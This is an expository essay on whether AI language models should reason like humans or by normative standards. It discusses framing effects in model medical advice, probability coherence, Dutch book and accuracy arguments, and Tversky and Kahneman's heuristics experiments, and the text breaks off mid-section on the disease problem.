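# Should AI Reasoning Match Human Heuristics or Normative Standards of Rationality?

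## The question and the terms it needs

People mostly reason by rules of thumb rather than by the rules of logic or probability theory. These rules of thumb serve them well in many situations and mislead them in others, often in ways that psychologists can predict. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn chiefly from text that people wrote, and many people now ask them for advice on medicine, money and law. Researchers disagree about whether such a system should reason as people do or follow the rules that logicians, statisticians and economists have worked out for an ideal reasoner. They disagree partly about facts, but a good part of the disagreement comes from words such as "rational", "biased" and "human-like", which different authors use differently.

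### One treatment, two descriptions

Suppose a patient asks a model whether to have an operation. The patient writes that 90 of every 100 people survive it, and the model recommends going ahead. Another patient in the same condition writes that 10 of every 100 people die, and the model advises against it. Both patients reported the same fact. Psychologists call this kind of shift a framing effect.

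Tests have found something close to it. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, gave short clinical cases to OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered in the role of 500 invented clinicians. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that 75% of the answers recommended lung cancer surgery when the case gave survival statistics for the operation, but only 12% did when it gave mortality statistics instead. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 in earlier studies of physicians. Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no such effect on this case.

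Both of those models are old. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Each prompt stated either the chance of a good outcome or the chance of not getting it, and the models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of comparisons, but almost never between yes and no (0.63%). The most common change was from "uncertain" under the positive wording to "no" under the negative one, so a realistic version of the opening example is a model that tells one patient it is uncertain and tells the other no. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) found that framing lowered the agreement between models' conclusions for both technical and plain-language questions about treatments.

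McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Of 100 patients given each treatment, 10 died during or soon after surgery and none during radiation, but after five years 34 surgical patients were alive, compared with 22 radiation patients. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), report that 18% of respondents preferred radiation when they read how many patients live, and 44% when they read how many die. The effect of the wording was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

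What is wrong with that depends on the standard. Tversky and Kahneman appeal to invariance, the principle that a preference between options should not depend on how someone describes them. They consider it so basic that most theorists assume it without stating it. By this standard, the fault lies in the combination of answers. Either surgery or radiation may be right for a given patient, depending on how that patient weighs an early risk against later years of life, but no way of weighing them supports surgery under one wording and radiation under the other. This is a failure of coherence, which is the agreement of a reasoner's beliefs or choices with one another. It leaves open the question of accuracy, which is whether beliefs or predictions agree with the facts.

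The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of this line of research, denies that invariance is a general norm. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), he discusses a doctor who can describe the results of a heart operation as 90% of patients alive after five years or as 10% dead. To decide sensibly, the patient also needs to know how many survive without the operation. The doctor hasn't said, but the choice of wording gives a clue. In experiments that Gigerenzer cites, 80 to 94% of participants chose the survival wording when they knew that fewer patients survive without surgery. A listener who responds more favorably to that wording may therefore be picking up an implicit recommendation. Gigerenzer also cites a review of 40 framing studies, which found the effect for surgery but no evidence of it for medication or immunization, or where people faced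 real decisions.

His argument works better for the heart operation than for the lung cancer problem, where respondents could read the figures for the alternative treatment in the same wording. How well it applies to a language model depends on who chose the words. A patient who repeats a doctor's phrase may be passing on the doctor's opinion. When a test template swaps one phrase for another, the wording conveys no opinion, but the model can't reliably tell the two situations apart.

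### Heuristics, biases and three kinds of question

A heuristic is a rule of thumb for making a judgment from only part of the available information, such as "If the figure is about survival, take it as good news." A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments from a stated standard. A heuristic may give excellent answers, and a bias may have a cause other than a heuristic. Calling something a bias also means accepting a standard. Tversky and Kahneman can call the shift in the treatment case a bias because they hold people to invariance. Gigerenzer rejects that standard and sees the same behaviour as social intelligence.

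Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, separates three questions. The descriptive question is how people reason, which psychologists answer with experiments and theories. The normative question is how one ought to reason or choose. Its answers are normative standards such as logic, probability theory and expected utility theory (roughly, choosing the option with the best average result, weighted by probability). These standards rest on philosophical and mathematical argument. The prescriptive question is what would help a given reasoner do better, and Baron likens answering it to engineering.

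Baron keeps these apart for two reasons. First, someone who assumed that people are rational and derived the norms from their behaviour would have to conclude that nobody needs help. Second, a norm can make poor advice. Working out the expected utility of every option takes time, and the loss of that time may outweigh the gain from a better choice, in which case a person does better with a heuristic even by the norm's own measure. The same three questions apply to machines: what a model does, what it ought to do, and which change to its training or instructions would bring it closer to what it ought to do.

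The prescriptive question is the easiest to answer in the treatment case. Gigerenzer's remedy is to state both outcomes, that 90% of patients are alive and 10% are dead. Tversky and Kahneman's analysis supports the same remedy, since invariance would hold if people recoded every description into one common form. When Zhang and colleagues gave three models both probabilities, the advice changed category in 6.7% of comparisons, down from 34.2%. The lower rate is about how often repeated runs on identical wording disagreed. Instructing the models to work out the missing probability and disregard the phrasing reduced the rate only to 22.8%. The remedy does not settle the normative dispute, because Tversky and Kahneman can say it removes the cause of an error, while Gigerenzer can say it removes a hint.

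### How a language model is made

A language model starts as a base model, a network trained only to predict text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may simply continue with a question about Germany, as in a list of quiz questions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) adds that base models reproduce the patterns in their training text indiscriminately, including misinformation. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give the model examples of instructions with good responses to imitate. They also collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better and adjust the model toward the preferred kind. For tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and programming, they also reward correct results, a method that the *International AI Safety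 Report 2026* calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Human habits of thought can therefore enter the model through the training text, the example responses and the ratings. A program that checks a sum does not have these habits, although a person still decided what it should check.

Many models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that precedes the answer. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how one medical model was trained to do this. Each training example combined a reasoning trace with a reference answer, using tags to mark each part, and training made the model more likely to produce text in that form. The trace is therefore output, like the answer. A trace is legible if an overseer, the person who must judge whether the model's answer or reasoning is sound, can understand it. A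 legible trace may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what actually produced the answer.

### Four aims for artificial intelligence

The choice between human and ideal reasoning is much older than language models. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, sort the field's aims by whether a system should resemble people or be rational, and by whether its thought or its behaviour matters. Alan Turing's test is about acting humanly, since a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written replies from a person's. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon pursued thinking humanly with an early program, the General Problem Solver. They wanted it to solve problems the way people do, so they compared the order and timing of its steps with those of human subjects. Thinking rationally has its roots in Aristotle's syllogisms and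 grew into formal logic and, for uncertain matters, probability theory. Acting rationally means doing whatever has the best expected outcome, and it can happen without inference, as when a person recoils from a hot stove.

Russell and Norvig favour designing AI to act rationally, and report that most of the field has taken the same approach. They point out that engineers achieved flight once they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. They concede that always taking the best possible action is impossible in complex environments because it would take too much computation.

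Language models fall partly under acting humanly and partly under acting rationally. Training a base model comes close to the first, since the network improves by predicting what a person would have written next. Training with rewards for verified answers belongs with the second. Developers now apply both to the same system, in that order, so its behaviour starts out human-like whether or not they wanted it to.

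### What "match" can mean

AI reasoning could match human reasoning in at least three ways. A model may give the answers that people give, reach them by the process that people use, or present its reasoning in a form that people use, with reasons, steps and a conclusion in familiar language. The first two correspond to acting humanly and thinking humanly in Russell and Norvig's scheme. The scheme has no separate category for presentation, although that is the part an overseer reads.

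In the lung cancer case, GPT-4's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, but possibly for different reasons. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the human shift to how people value outcomes. People see outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point and do not convert one description into the other, so cutting immediate deaths from 10% to zero impresses them more than raising survival from 90% to 100%. Something similar may happen inside GPT-4. But the model may equally have learned from medical writing that survival figures tend to accompany recommendations, or its training text may have included the 1982 experiment itself. The percentages of recommended operations do not distinguish between these explanations.

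Gemini-1.0-Pro differed from people in another respect. Like GPT-4, it presented its advice much as a person would, writing in the role of a clinician, but the wording of the statistics did not affect its answers. A model could also share the human process without giving human answers, though this is harder to observe. For example, it might value outcomes as gains and losses, as people do, but react less strongly to losses and so recommend surgery under both wordings.

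The way a model presents its reasoning can change a great deal while its answers barely change. In a later experiment, reported in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) added to ten clinical cases a request that OpenAI's model keep cognitive biases in mind. The responses became 50% longer and discussed such biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

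Researchers do not always keep these senses apart. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models 12 reasoning tasks from psychology and scored each reply separately as correct or incorrect and as human-like or not. They counted a reply as human-like if it made a familiar human mistake or gave a correct answer with sound reasoning. A correct answer with faulty reasoning counted as not human-like. They also found replies in which the explanation reached the right conclusion but the final answer was different. Their scoring works well for catching such mismatches between written reasoning and answer, but it cannot show what process produced either.

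### Three standards for a model

In the treatment case, whether a model reasons well depends on the standard used to judge it. If the standard is human-likeness, a model would pass if its recommendations shifted by 34 points with the wording, as physicians' did. GPT-4 would fail for shifting too much and Gemini-1.0-Pro for not shifting at all. That standard seems wrong for a medical adviser, but it is what a psychologist would want for a program that stands in for human subjects.

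If the standard is conformity to a norm, here invariance, any shift in the model's advice counts against it. Gemini-1.0-Pro passes on this case. A model that advised every patient against every operation would also pass, which is why Zhang and colleagues warn that consistent advice can still be bad.

The remaining standard is success in the environment where people use the model, meaning how well its advice turns out for those who follow it. Neither framing experiment can show whether a model meets this standard. Wang and Redelmeier used invented cases and did not follow any patients, and most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios give too little information about the person's aims for any one answer to be right. To apply this standard, a researcher would have to find out how patients and doctors actually word such questions, how often the wording gives a useful hint, and what happened to the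 patients.

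## Normative standards: logic, probability and expected utility

Researchers who judge a language model's reasoning against a normative standard usually take that standard from logic or probability theory. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, for example, count a reasoner as rational if it follows the rules of both, a view that the philosopher Edward Stein calls the Standard Picture of rationality. Economists add expected utility theory as a rule for making choices. Philosophers have tried to show that anyone who breaks these rules is worse off as a result. The mathematics behind their arguments is secure, but the other premises are open to dispute.

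### Deductive logic

An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The premises "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" entail that the match is off. The same rule and "the match is on" entail that it is not raining. But the rule and "the match is off" do not entail that it is raining, because the match may be off for another reason.

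A person who sees that an absurd conclusion follows from their beliefs can accept the conclusion or give up one of the beliefs, so validity alone does not determine what to believe. Two further norms connect logic with belief. Consistency forbids believing every member of a set of statements that cannot all be true. Closure requires believing whatever follows from one's other beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a short argument for consistency between two beliefs. A true belief scores R, a false belief scores −W, and a suspended judgment scores zero, with W greater than R. Someone who believes two incompatible statements scores R − W if one of them is true and −2W if neither is. Both scores are below zero, so suspending judgment on both is better in either case.

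The argument fails for larger sets. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and let R be 1 and W be 9. A person who believes of every ticket that it will lose has 99 true beliefs and one false one, for a score of 99 − 9 = 90. Suspending judgment on every ticket scores zero, so the person scores better by holding 100 beliefs that cannot all be true. Closure would also require this person to believe that no ticket will win, which is false. A natural solution is to give up all-or-nothing belief here and say that each ticket has a 99% chance of losing.

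### Probability and Bayes's rule

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent in the technical sense if they obey the probability axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states as follows:

- P(A) is at least 0 for every statement A.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not".
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

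It follows that P(not A) = 1 − P(A). It also follows that "rain and wind" cannot be more probable than "rain", because the probability of rain is the sum of the probabilities of rain with wind and rain without it.

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero. Bayes's rule follows directly:

P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B)

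Suppose the chance of rain is 0.2, and dark clouds appear on 90% of mornings before rain and 30% of mornings before dry weather. The chance of dark clouds is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the chance of rain given dark clouds is 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43.

This only relates credences a person holds at one time. Conditionalization is the norm for changing them. Someone who learns B for certain, and nothing else, should adopt their old P(A | B) as their new credence in A. In the example, a person who sees dark clouds should move their credence from 0.2 to 0.43.

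### Expected utility

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their theory of choice in 1944. The idea of weighting the value of outcomes by their probability was already old, and HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* puts their main impact in the attempt to base it on axioms about preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any option that leads to various outcomes with given probabilities. There are four axioms:

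- Completeness: for any lotteries x and y, the person finds x at least as good as y, or y at least as good as x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Independence: x is at least as good as y exactly when a chance p of x, and otherwise z, is at least as good as the same chance of y, and otherwise z. This holds for every z and every p above zero.
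- Continuity: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can assign each outcome x a utility u(x) so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Columbia University's *Expected-Utility Axioms (Von Neumann & Morgenstern, 1947)* gives the formula for expected utility as the sum of u(x) × p(x) over all outcomes x, where p(x) is the probability of x. Only the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary.

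Suppose someone values a dry day without an umbrella at 10, a dry day carrying one at 8, a wet day with one at 6, and getting soaked at 0. When the chance of rain is 0.2, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7.6 and leaving it has 8, so the person should leave it. When dark clouds raise the chance to 0.43, the figures are about 7.1 and 5.7, so the person should take it. Expected utility theory restricts how preferences fit together but not their content, so a preference for getting soaked can also be rational.

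Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with objective chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that other theorists, including Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, interpreted the probabilities as degrees of belief. Most real decisions require that interpretation because nobody knows the objective chances.

Some of the axioms are more convincing than others. A person with no settled preference between a career in music and one in law violates completeness, but it is hard to see why that is irrational. Defenders of independence argue that if two gambles both yield z when a coin lands tails, only what happens on heads can matter to the choice between them. Critics reply that people may reasonably care about a gamble as a whole, for instance whether it guarantees a prize, and many people violate the axiom in choices that the economist Maurice Allais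 devised.

### The Dutch book

Suppose someone is willing to buy or sell either of two tickets: one at $0.40 that pays $1 if there is both rain and wind, and one at $0.30 that pays $1 if there is rain. A bookmaker sells them the "rain and wind" ticket and buys the "rain" ticket from them.

| Weather | "Rain and wind", bought at $0.40 | "Rain", sold at $0.30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | +$0.60 | −$0.70 | −$0.10 |
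| Rain, no wind | −$0.40 | −$0.70 | −$1.10 |
| No rain | −$0.40 | +$0.30 | −$0.10 |

The person loses at least $0.10 whatever the weather. The philosopher Alan Hajek defines a Dutch book as a set of bets bought or sold at prices that guarantee a net loss. Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in the 1920s, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it. Prices that violate the probability axioms always allow a Dutch book. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices satisfy the axioms.

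Using this theorem to argue about belief requires assuming that a person's credence in a statement determines what price they consider fair for a bet on it. A person with incoherent credences will then find acceptable a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. If it is irrational to be open to a guaranteed loss that one could have avoided, people ought to have coherent credences.

One objection, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an incoherent person may never meet a clever bookmaker and can refuse to bet with one. Incoherence can also guarantee a gain. If the person in the example sold the "rain and wind" ticket and bought the "rain" ticket, they would gain at least $0.10 in every case. Hajek calls the parallel argument, that people ought to be incoherent in order to be open to certain gains, the Czech Book. He answers it by supposing that people accept favourable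 bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent person would then also accept that profitable pair of trades, so incoherence brings no special advantage and still exposes a person to loss.

Ramsey and de Finetti saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and on that reading losing money is only a sign of it. The person in the example values one ticket above another that pays out in all the same circumstances and more. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* likewise compares being more confident of P than of "P or Q" with believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". This version of the argument applies even to someone who refuses to bet, but it assumes that anyone who finds each of two bets fair should also find the pair fair.

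The axioms also require full confidence in every tautology, including those too complicated for anyone to recognize. If a person cannot tell whether a long formula is a tautology, assigning it a probability of 0.5 seems more reasonable than assigning it 1, although 0.5 allows a Dutch book if it is a tautology.

It is unclear which credences to test in a language model. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave each model every task ten times and often got different answers to the same prompt. Before testing a model for coherence, a researcher must decide whether its credence is the number in one reply, the average over many replies, or something inside the network that the replies reflect only roughly.

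### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity also appeals to a sure loss. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and now holds A. They pay a dollar to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. They now have A again but are $3 poorer, and their preferences give them no reason to refuse the same trades again. The argument assumes that people will pay a little for whatever they prefer, that they consider each trade separately, and that paying to end up with what one already had is irrational.

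Someone who foresees the third trade can refuse the first, though that means turning down an exchange they would welcome on its own. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), raise a different objection, that sensible behaviour can break such rules. They adapt the economist Amartya Sen's case of a polite dinner guest who is offered a fruit basket with one apple in it. He takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. His choice between an apple and nothing therefore reverses when a second apple is added as a third option, which a fixed ranking of options does not allow.

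A defender of the rule can answer that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options, so no preference has reversed. That seems right about the guest, but if a theorist may redescribe the options whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no choice can ever violate the rule. Sen concluded that one cannot tell whether choices are consistent without looking at the person's aims, values or norms. The dispute about framing also depends on what counts as the same option.

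### The argument from accuracy

The most direct argument for coherence concerns accuracy rather than money. A forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.2 and no rain a probability of 0.9. These add up to 1.1, so the forecast is incoherent. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what does not). A lower score is better.

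| Forecast (rain, no rain) | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.90) | 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.450 | 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.050 |
| (0.15, 0.85) | 0.85² + 0.85² = 1.445 | 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 |

The coherent forecast is better by 0.005 in both cases, so the forecaster could have known in advance that it would be more accurate. The reason is easy to see on a graph, where coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between (1, 0), which represents certain rain, and (0, 1), which represents certain dry weather. Moving from (0.2, 0.9) to the nearest point on that line, (0.15, 0.85), brings the forecast closer to both ends.

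De Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better however things turn out, and that no other set scores better than a coherent one in every case. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce based an argument for the probability axioms on this result. Its premises are that more accurate credences are better, that the Brier score or a similar score measures accuracy, and that it is irrational to keep credences when another set is certain to be more accurate.

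The advantage of coherence depends on how inaccuracy is measured. If one adds up the gaps without squaring them, both forecasts score 1.7 in the rain and 0.3 in dry weather, so the coherent one loses its advantage. Defenders rule out that measure because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks rain 70% likely would expect the best score from announcing 100%. Defenders instead require a measure by which anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score best. Joyce justifies this requirement by arguing that any coherent set of credences could be the one rational response to some body of evidence. Hajek has criticized this step, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended it. The requirement gives coherent credences a protection that incoherent ones lack, which is uncomfortably close to what the argument was meant to prove.

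Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that accuracy can conflict with evidence. Suppose a person knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every forecast that is certain to get a better Brier score gives heads a probability other than 0.7, so adopting one would mean departing from a known fact. But the same fact fixes the chance of tails at 0.3. The forecast (0.7, 0.3) will not score better on every toss, but its expected score is 0.42, which is better than the original's 0.51. The evidence therefore gives the person a good reason to be coherent.

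### Coherent and wrong

De Finetti's theorem guarantees that an incoherent forecaster could do better with some coherent forecast, but not that coherent forecasters do better than incoherent ones. Someone who gives rain 0.95 and no rain 0.05 is coherent, yet receives a penalty of 1.805 if the day stays dry. The incoherent forecaster's penalty on the same day is 0.05. Incoherence added only 0.005 to that penalty, less than 1/300 of what the coherent forecaster's confidence in the wrong outcome added to theirs.

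In a much graver example from Arkes and colleagues, a person who is 99% confident that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% confident that it does has coherent beliefs. Someone who is 99.9% confident that it does and 1% confident that it does not has incoherent beliefs, but ones far closer to the evidence. Arkes and colleagues cite an estimate that some 330,000 people died because South Africa's government held beliefs like the first person's and did not introduce a timely treatment programme.

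Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, how common prostate cancer is, how often the screening test detects it, how often the test gives a false alarm, and how likely a man with a positive result is to have cancer. They checked whether each person's answers were consistent with Bayes's rule and, separately, how well they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is a single study on one topic, but a test that checks only whether a model's probabilities are consistent could likewise pass a model whose beliefs are inaccurate.

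### Has incoherence cost anyone anything?

If incoherent people were constantly losing money, psychologists and economists should have noticed. Arkes and colleagues found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive preferences, but no case of a person whom others kept exploiting. They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether reversals left people worse off. In one of those, an experimenter repeatedly traded against the participants. A third of choices were reversals at first, half as many after three rounds, and fewer than 5% after nine. Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of harm and received ten studies, only one of which warranted a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that broke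 the rule that "rain and wind" cannot be more likely than "rain". An earlier experiment by Tversky and Kahneman had found much the same with real payoffs.

Arkes and colleagues add that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none, since most of these studies did not test for it. The four that did can also support the other side. Participants lost money once someone exploited their reversals, and they then mostly stopped making them, as one would expect if the norm were good advice. Their losses were short-lived because they learned, but a language model normally does not change between conversations, so a user who finds an exploitable inconsistency can use it again, and so can everyone that user tells.

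### Large problems and small worlds

Full coherence is also unattainable for any reasoner with many beliefs. A complete set of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no questions covers more than a billion combinations of answers. Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables depend directly on others, reduce the number of probabilities needed, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in them is NP-hard. No known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time as the networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

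A limited reasoner can still use the norm. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have extended the Dutch book and accuracy arguments to degrees of incoherence. In the weather example, a forecaster who moves only halfway to coherence, to (0.175, 0.875), scores about 1.446 in the rain and 0.046 in dry weather, better than before in both cases, though how much effort it takes to get closer is a separate question.

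Savage, who gave expected utility theory its most influential modern form in 1954, restricted it for another reason. His theory applies to what he called small worlds, such as lotteries, in which the decision maker can list every possible state of the world and every consequence of every act. Savage thought that even planning a picnic or playing chess could not be fully analyzed this way. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) complains that psychologists nevertheless came to treat the theory as a universal norm for individual decisions. His complaint has some force for a model that advises on careers or lawsuits, where the most important outcome may be one nobody thought to list. Even there, the model should not give "rain and wind" a higher probability than "rain", because that rule applies without a complete list of possibilities.

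### Where the norms get their authority

The arguments for coherence all rest at some point on a judgment that readers are expected to share, for instance that a certain loss is bad. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1981), in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?*, argued from this dependence on intuition that no experiment can show people's underlying ability to reason, their competence, to be irrational. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) reconstructs his argument as follows. A normative theory of reasoning has no evidence except people's intuitions about which inferences are right, so theorists look for the simplest set of principles that fits most of those intuitions. A psychologist who wants to describe competence starts from the same intuitions and idealizes them in the same way, so the two theories must agree. Cohen accepts that people make mistakes,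 but he treats these as errors of performance, due to inattention or poor memory, much as a slip of the tongue does not show that a speaker doesn't know the grammar.

This account of justification goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued that people justify rules of inference and particular inferences by bringing them into agreement with each other. They give up a rule if it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls later called this state of agreement reflective equilibrium.

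Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, reply with examples of bad rules that pass Goodman's test. Many gamblers believe that a number becomes more likely to come up the longer it has failed to appear. They bet accordingly, and there is no reason to think they would reject the rule if they heard it stated. Henry Coppée, a professor of philosophy, taught it in an 1874 edition of his logic textbook. In another example, 581 of 664 treated patients and 287 of 328 untreated patients recover, a rate of 87.5% in both groups. Many people conclude from the treated patients' recoveries alone that the treatment works, and they endorse the general rule behind that conclusion. If Goodman were right, both rules would be justified for the people who hold them.

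Goodman's defenders can say that such an equilibrium isn't stable, because a little teaching would upset it. Stich and Nisbett accept that teaching often works. They propose that when people call an inference unjustified, they are comparing it with the principles that experts in that kind of reasoning accept after reflection. This fits how people behave when a statistician corrects them. But Coppée's textbook is a problem for the proposal, because in 1874 he would have been considered an expert. Stich says that the expert standard evolves, which helps only if there is reason to think it improves. Mathematical proof and the record of predictions provide such reasons, and neither rests on intuition alone.

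Stich replies to Cohen that reasoning competence may vary from person to person, as linguistic competence does. If it does, Cohen's method yields several normative theories and no way to choose between them. Judging each person by their own competence would excuse any stupid inference that came naturally to them, and following the majority would endorse common mistakes. In *Rationality and reflective equilibrium*, Stein (1994) also denies that either Cohen's general argument or the version based on reflective equilibrium shows that people are rational. He concludes in *Without Good Reason* that whether people are rational is an empirical question.

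Cohen's argument would be no more convincing if applied to a language model. A model trained on enough gamblers' advice might both follow the gambler's rule and endorse it when asked. Its practice and its principles would then agree, but the rule would still be wrong, because each spin of a roulette wheel is independent of the spins before it.

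## Heuristics and biases: when a human answer counts as an error

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman did much to make human rationality a subject for experiment. From the early 1970s, they gave people short problems for which logic or probability theory seemed to determine the answer, or at least rule some answers out. When most people made the same mistake, Tversky and Kahneman treated it as a clue to the heuristic behind it, much as vision researchers use optical illusions to study how sight works. Psychologists call this research the heuristics and biases programme. Its critics accept most of the results but deny that the common answers are always mistakes.

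### Three heuristics

Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), describe three heuristics, which they consider useful in general but sometimes badly misleading.

Representativeness means judging how likely a person is to belong to a category by how closely the person resembles its typical member. In one experiment, participants read personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer. The experimenters told one group that the sketches came at random from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. By Bayes's rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the first group (70/30 divided by 30/70), but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. One sketch, of an able and well-liked man called Dick, contained nothing to distinguish the professions, and both groups put his chance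 of being an engineer at 50%. With no sketch, they correctly answered 70% and 30%. The participants therefore knew how to use the base rate, the share of engineers in the pool, but stopped using it once they had a description, a pattern called base-rate neglect.

Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Participants who heard a list of well-known men and women each time wrongly thought that the sex with the more famous names was more numerous.

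Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to a starting number. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune spin, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320, gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512.

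Each participant in the wheel experiment saw only one number, so none of them gave inconsistent answers. The evidence of error is that two similar groups gave different answers because of a number that had nothing to do with Africa. An experiment can show incoherence when the same person compares both options.

### Linda the bank teller

The best-known experiment of that kind concerns an invented woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and joined antinuclear protests. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone, just as "rain and wind" can't be more probable than "rain",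 yet 85% of the students chose the second answer. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy and attribute it to representativeness, which means judging probability by resemblance. Most people in another group said that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. When the description said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

Much of their article is an attempt to find a version of the problem that people get right.

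| Version of the Linda problem | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each statement | 82% |
| Rate them, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for a hypothetical $10 | 56% |
| Rate them (graduate students who had taken statistics courses) | 36% |

Some of these versions test whether people misread the question, for instance by taking "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman also asked physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lungs was to have them. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Of 62 physicians asked how they had read the question, 60 said they had taken each symptom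 to be one of possibly several, which rules out this kind of misreading as the explanation.

Tversky and Kahneman call a departure from a norm a fallacy only if most people who gave the answer would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real error, not just one of wording, and that they should have known better. Physicians who discussed their answers in a group were mostly surprised and dismayed, and did not defend them. One student, however, accepted the rule and said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Like Goodman's account of justification, the criterion depends on what people accept after reflection. It has a similar weakness, because some people will agree with a professor whatever they think. Still, it requires more than a mismatch between an answer and a textbook.

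### The disease problem

The disease problem is a framing experiment, like the lung cancer problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

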